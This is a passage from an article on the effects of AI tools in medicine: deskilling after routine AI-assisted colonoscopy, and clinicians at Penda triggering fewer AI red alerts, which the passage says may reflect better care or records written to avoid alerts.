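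Experts who rely on a model may lose the skill to work without it, even if it helps them today. The best-known evidence comes from colonoscopy, where image-recognition software points out growths that could become cancer. Sánchez describes a randomised trial in which such software raised the share of examinations that found a growth from 40.4 to 54.8 percent. In a different study, the rate for doctors working without AI fell from 28.4 to 22.4 percent after they had used it routinely. That study compared two periods rather than two randomly chosen groups, so a change in patients or workload could explain some of the drop. It also measured the skill of spotting things in images, which may fade faster than the ability to reason about a case.

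At Penda, officers seemed to learn from the program. The share of visits in which their first entries triggered a red alert fell from 45 to 35 percent during the first study. An officer who sees an alert within seconds gets prompt feedback, which medicine usually lacks. But the alert is based on the model's assessment, not on whether the patient recovered. Officers may have become better at treating patients, or at writing records that don't trigger alerts.
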